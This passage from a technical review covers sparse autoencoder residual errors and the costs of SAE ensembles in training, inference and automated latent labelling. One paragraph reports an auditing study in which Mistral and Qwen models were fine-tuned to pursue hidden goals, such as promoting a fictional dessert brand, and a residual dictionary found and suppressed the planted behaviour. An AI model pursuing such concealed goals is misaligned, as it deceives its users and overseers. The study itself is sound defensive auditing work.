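SAE Boost can work only if the residual contains something that a sparse dictionary can learn. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of this in public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error vector and tested it on other activations. The average $R^2$ across dimensions ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the SAE. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95.

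An SAE that lacks a feature would leave predictable errors. If the feature's direction $\mathbf f$ is a unit vector orthogonal to all the others, the reconstruction is missing $(\mathbf f^\top\mathbf a)\mathbf f$, which is linear in $\mathbf a$. Errors from selecting the wrong latents would usually be nonlinear.

To test whether the two kinds of error differ, Engels and colleagues split the error of a Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 16,000 latents into a linear and a nonlinear part, then trained a new SAE on each. The new SAEs explained 46% of the variance in the linear part and 41% in the nonlinear part, so the nonlinear part isn't simply noise. Latents from the linear part were also about five percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are smaller than you might expect from the names "linear" and "nonlinear".

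In the middle layers, wider SAEs with the same L0 had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. If this continues, adding latents will recover missing linear features and then stop helping, unless L0 also rises. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that the $R^2$ for the error vector gives every dimension equal weight, so it isn't the share of the total error that a linear map can predict. The survey also cautions that predictable error isn't necessarily interpretable. Part of the activation may be dense, with many directions in use on most tokens. A sparsity penalty would leave some of that part in the residual even if training succeeded perfectly, and a sparse add-on would be poorly suited to capturing it. The residual still matters to the language model, whatever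 it contains. In an experiment the survey cites, removing the residual-stream errors from an SAE-based model of a circuit severely disrupted it.

Specialised text provides more direct evidence that general SAEs miss features. The errors of O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAEs were less linearly predictable than those of Gemma Scope, as one would expect if the medical SAEs had learned features that the general ones lacked. But the medical SAEs' nonlinear error was a larger share of the activations' variance, so specialisation seems to have helped only with the linear part of the error.

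Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a compatible result from theory. He derives conditions that any optimal sparse dictionary must satisfy, some of which limit what it can leave in its residual. Real SAEs met these conditions on their training data, but failed them increasingly as the test data became less similar to it. A dictionary close to a local optimum for web text can therefore be far from one for another kind of text.

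### Other dictionaries that grow from their residuals

*When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps more narrowly. Its SAE learns a graph in which specific latents have one or more broader latents as parents. When a latent and all its parents fire together, the method checks whether the remaining error keeps pointing in the same direction. If it does, the method reuses an existing latent that matches the direction or creates a new one.

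On Gemma 2 2B, this step made 161 such completions in the second training cycle and 12 in the fifth, in a dictionary of 30,720 latents. The method checks only errors that occur alongside a known parent relation, so the low counts don't mean the residual was nearly empty. The final SAE explained 67.0% of the variance, compared with 66.8% for an ordinary one at the same L0. The main ablations cover two other parts of the method, so there is no separate measure of what the new latents contributed.

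Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, use a residual dictionary to examine a new language model rather than a new text domain. They first train a shared dictionary of 65,536 latents on four models. To add a fifth, they fit only a linear decoder that predicts its activations from the shared latents. They then train a second SAE to reconstruct the error left by this prediction. Its encoder takes this residual as input, as in ordinary boosting.

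Wu and Che tested the method on Mistral and Qwen models fine-tuned to pursue hidden goals, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The top-ranked latent in the residual dictionary represented the planted behaviour in all six runs, with three seeds per model. On Mistral, this was not true of either a new SAE or a dictionary shared between two models. Intervening through the residual dictionary also stopped the planted behaviours and left matched controls unchanged.

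This is the clearest evidence here that a residual can contain a feature that affects what a model does, and that different seeds can find it. But the planted behaviours were distinctive, and the researchers knew what to look for. The shared dictionary also left 59% of the variance unexplained on Mistral and 73% on Qwen, so a latent in the residual dictionary may represent something ordinary that the shared latents predicted badly.

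## What ensembles cost in training, inference and dictionary size

An ensemble of eight SAEs takes roughly eight to eleven times as much GPU time to train as one base SAE. It also has eight times as many latents, and labelling them with a good language model can cost far more than training.

### Training time

Gadgil and colleagues timed one run of each method on a single H100, a data-centre GPU. The multiples of the base SAE's time are calculations:

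| Language model | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 3 h 2 min | 19 h 2 min (6.3×) | 24 h 16 min (8.0×) | 32 h 26 min (10.7×) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 h 43 min | 29 h 29 min (5.2×) | 45 h 44 min (8.0×) | 48 h 17 min (8.4×) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11 h 7 min | 59 h 41 min (5.4×) | 88 h 56 min (8.0×) | 125 h 26 min (11.3×) |
| Pythia-70M | 21 min | 3 h 48 min (10.9×) | 3 h 56 min (11.2×) | 5 h 35 min (16.0×) |

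For the first three models, the bagging time is eight times the base time to the minute, so it was probably calculated rather than measured. The Pythia-70M row doesn't fit this pattern. If its bagging time is right, the base SAE took about 30 minutes rather than 21, and the multiples for the expanded SAE and boosting drop to 7.7 and 11.4.

On the three larger-scale runs, the expanded SAE has eight times as many latents as the base SAE but takes five to six times as long to train. Some of the work, such as running the language model to produce activations, doesn't depend on the size of the SAE. If the rest grows in proportion to the number of latents, this fixed work takes up 25% of the base SAE's training time on GELU-1L, 41% on Pythia-160M and 38% on Gemma. Bagging with eight separate runs repeats the fixed work in each run. Training all eight SAEs side by side on one stream of activations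 would avoid the repetition and bring bagging close to the expanded SAE's training time.

Bagging is also easy to speed up with more hardware. Eight GPUs in parallel could finish the Gemma ensemble in about 11 hours. Boosting can split each round across several GPUs, but must run the rounds one after another.

### Rerunning earlier SAEs or storing residuals

Boosting takes longer than bagging even on a single GPU because round $j$ reruns all $j-1$ frozen SAEs on every training activation. For eight SAEs, that adds up to 28 extra passes over the data. If one pass takes a fraction $\varphi$ of a base run, the total for $J$ SAEs, in base runs, is

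$$J+\varphi\,\frac{J(J-1)}{2}$$

The published times give a $\varphi$ of about 0.12 on Gemma, 0.10 on GELU-1L and 0.02 on Pythia-160M. The last value is suspiciously low, but each time comes from a single run. Boosting's extra training time grows with the square of the ensemble's size, so 16 boosted SAEs on Gemma would take about as long as 30 base runs, compared with 16 for bagging.

Saving the residuals to disk would avoid most of this. For Gemma, 800 million tokens with 2,304 entries each, at 2 bytes per entry, take up about 3.7 terabytes, compared with 1.2 terabytes for Pythia-160M and 0.8 for GELU-1L. One copy is enough, because each round's residuals can overwrite the previous ones. Reading the Gemma file in the time its base run took would require about 92 megabytes per second, which an ordinary disk can sustain.

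With stored residuals, the language model runs only once and the 28 extra passes fall to seven. On the assumptions above, boosting on Gemma would take about 6.2 base runs instead of 11.3, not counting any disk wait time. Most of boosting's extra training time therefore seems avoidable, although its rounds would still have to run in order.

### Inference time

Gadgil and colleagues also timed forward passes over ten batches on an A100, an older GPU. These are the Gemma results, with 95% confidence intervals:

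| Method | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|
| Base SAE | 0.302 ± 0.503 |
| Expanded SAE | 0.338 ± 0.551 |
| Naive bagging | 1.400 ± 0.515 |
| Boosting | 1.630 ± 0.910 |

By the reported times, the ensembles are about five times slower than the base SAE, but they may be about 15 times slower once the GPU has warmed up. The base SAE's interval includes negative times, which suggests that one batch, probably the first, took most of the total. If the other nine took equal time, each took about 0.08 seconds with the base SAE and 1.2 seconds with either ensemble.

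Much of bagging's delay seems to come from its implementation. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, so a bagged ensemble, unlike a boosted one, can run as one wide SAE. It should then be about as fast as the expanded SAE, which has the same number of latents.

Gadgil and colleagues consider the differences unimportant in practice, which seems right for most research. If a batch held 10,000 tokens, as in training, the boosted ensemble would take 27 minutes to process 10 million tokens, and the base SAE would take five minutes.

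### Labelling the latents

Timing measurements don't include the cost of interpreting the latents. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, measured what two ways of labeling a latent cost with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model. The first method writes a description in a single call, while the second makes 13 calls, testing competing descriptions on new text and revising them. They also projected the cost of the second method with GPT-5.4, a stronger model.

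A stricter check costs more. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs on a model that predicts protein structures. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 four protein fragments on which a latent fires and one on which it is not expected to fire, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Testing 141 latents took 5,640 requests and cost $28.76.

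The last two columns apply these prices to the Gemma SAEs:

| Method | Per latent | One base SAE (16,128 latents) | Ensemble of eight (129,024 latents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single description, GPT-4o-mini | $0.0002 | $3 | $26 |
| Testing and revision, GPT-4o-mini | $0.0061 | $98 | $790 |
| Testing and revision, GPT-5.4 | $0.124 | $2,000 | $16,000 |
| Odd-one-out test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.20 | $3,300 | $26,000 |

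The projected price in the GPT-5.4 row may be too low, because the same projection put GPT-4o-mini at $0.0019 per latent, less than a third of the measured price. The prompts in the last row contain protein data, so a language-model SAE could cost more or less to test.

At an assumed $3 per H100-hour, training costs about $270 for the bagged Gemma ensemble and $380 for the boosted one. Basic descriptions of the latents cost much less than training, but careful testing with a strong model costs dozens of times more. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that it could label 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for between $1,300 and $8,500, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Much of the saving came from replacing simulation scoring, which needed about 24,000 prompt tokens, with detection, which needed fewer than 800.

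Merging duplicates before labelling would reduce the number of latents to label in a bagged ensemble. In the Gemma ensemble, 58,860 latents have no near-duplicate. If the rest form groups of two to eight, the dictionary has about 68,000 to 94,000 distinct directions, and merging would save 27% to 48% of the labelling. Finding the duplicates takes about 8 billion comparisons, which a GPU can do in seconds. Deciding which of them are interchangeable is harder, because latents with a similarity of 0.7 can have quite different effects. Boosted latents have few near-duplicates, so merging them would save almost no labelling.

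### Labelling only the latents that recur

A bagged ensemble already contains several runs, so researchers could see which latents recur and label those first. Jedryszek and Crook tested this kind of filter with three seeds. Of their 141 latents, 17 were stable enough to pass the filter, and the judge found nine of these interpretable. Testing all 141 would have found 17 interpretable latents, so the filter missed almost half of them, but it reduced the cost per interpretable latent from $1.69 to $0.33.

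The missed latents included some of the most useful ones. Five latents in the study tracked functional sites in proteins, such as places that bind zinc, and the filter rejected four of them. A simpler filter, which needs only one SAE, kept latents that fire mostly on a single type of amino acid. It did better, finding 14 of the 17 interpretable latents after testing 25. However, Jedryszek and Crook chose this filter after seeing the results on the same latents, and the judge relied heavily on amino-acid type.

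The savings from filtering also exclude the cost of training the extra seeds. Jedryszek and Crook think training two more SAEs would probably cost more than the $28.76 needed to test every latent in their sample. But testing the full dictionary of 2,048 latents would cost about $420 without the filter and $43 with it, so the filter could save more than the extra runs cost. The extra runs can also reuse saved activations.

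### Searching and reading a larger dictionary

A larger dictionary makes it harder to find the right latent. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando searched one layer for latents specific to five language families. Statistical tests returned 8,353 candidates, but only 69 passed screening by a language model. The same tests on a dictionary eight times as large would probably return many more candidates, and if the dictionary were bagged, many of them would be copies of each other.

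Someone explaining a single token on Pythia-160M also has to read 1,024 active latents instead of 128. Saving the activations takes more space too. At 8 bytes per active latent, 10 million tokens on Gemma would take about 76 gigabytes for the base SAE, 220 for the boosted ensemble and 610 for the bagged one. The weights of eight SAEs take only about 2.4 gigabytes in 32-bit precision.

### Pooled dictionaries and add-ons

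A pooled dictionary requires many training runs, but they can run in parallel, and the resulting dictionary is no larger than that of a single SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues used up to 96 source runs, though their results suggest that far fewer would be enough.

About ten runs should be enough to remove most unstable latents. If an unstable latent has a 5% chance of appearing in any other run, it has less than a 1% chance of appearing in three or more of the nine others. If 10% of the 16,384 latents in each run are unstable, ten runs would contribute about 16,000 unstable latents to the pool, and only around 130 of them would appear in three or more other runs.

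Ten source runs on Gemma would cost about $330 at the assumed GPU price, and tuning the pooled SAE adds almost nothing. The pooled SAE's smaller dictionary would save about $690 on labelling with GPT-4o-mini, or $14,000 with GPT-5.4, compared with an unmerged ensemble of eight. Pooling could therefore be cheaper overall than bagging or boosting if people intend to label the dictionary carefully.

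Each add-on of Koriagin and colleagues has only 1,024 latents, so labelling it by testing and revision would cost about $6, and the original SAE keeps its existing labels. The saving in training is smaller because the language model and the frozen SAE still have to process all the text. Based on the Gemma breakdown above, training an add-on would be equivalent to roughly half a base run on the same number of tokens. About 200 million tokens, a fifth of what Koriagin and colleagues used, might be enough to avoid harming performance on general text.

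### What the extra cost achieves

The table compares the methods for an SAE the size of Gemma's. The figures for pooling, the add-on and stored residuals are estimates:

| Method | Training, in base runs | Latents to label | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded SAE | 5.4 | 129,024 | Lower reconstruction error |
| Naive bagging, eight SAEs | 8 | 129,024 before merging | Better detection with one latent |
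| Boosting, eight SAEs | 11.3, or about 6 with stored residuals | 129,024 | Lowest reconstruction error |
| Pooled dictionary | About 10 | 16,128 | Fewer unstable latents |
| Add-on for one domain | About 0.5 | 1,024 more | Better coverage of that domain |

The expanded SAE competes better with the ensembles on reconstruction than their final scores suggest. Its squared error is 17.9 on GELU-1L and 4.4 on Pythia-160M, compared with 35.1 and 24.7 for naive bagging, and it takes less time to train. Bagging has the lower error only on Gemma, at 234 compared with 472.

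Boosting has a lower error than the expanded SAE on all three models but takes more training time. If each boosted SAE after the first removed the same share of the remaining error, boosting would match the expanded SAE's error with six SAEs on GELU-1L, five on Pythia-160M and three on Gemma. Measured in base runs, boosting's training time would then be 7.4 on GELU-1L, 5.2 on Pythia-160M and 3.4 on Gemma, compared with 6.3, 5.2 and 5.4 for the expanded SAE. The published curves flatten towards eight SAEs, so the early rounds probably remove more than an equal share, and boosting would need somewhat less training time than these estimates.

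Smaller ensembles also make sense for bagging. The error that averaging can remove falls as $1/J$, so four SAEs give 86% of the reduction that eight give, with half the training and labelling. On Gemma, four would bring the error down to about 303.

Another way to use the compute to improve stability is to train for longer. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the overlap between seeds rose with the number of training activations. After 200 million, about 20% of latents had a match above 0.9, a much stricter threshold than the usual 0.7. SAEs trained repeatedly on only 12,288 activations shared almost nothing. But the gains shrink later in training, as the plateau that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2 shows. To get stable latents, switching from TopK to JumpReLU is probably worth trying before training ten SAEs, because it takes only one run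 of ordinary length.
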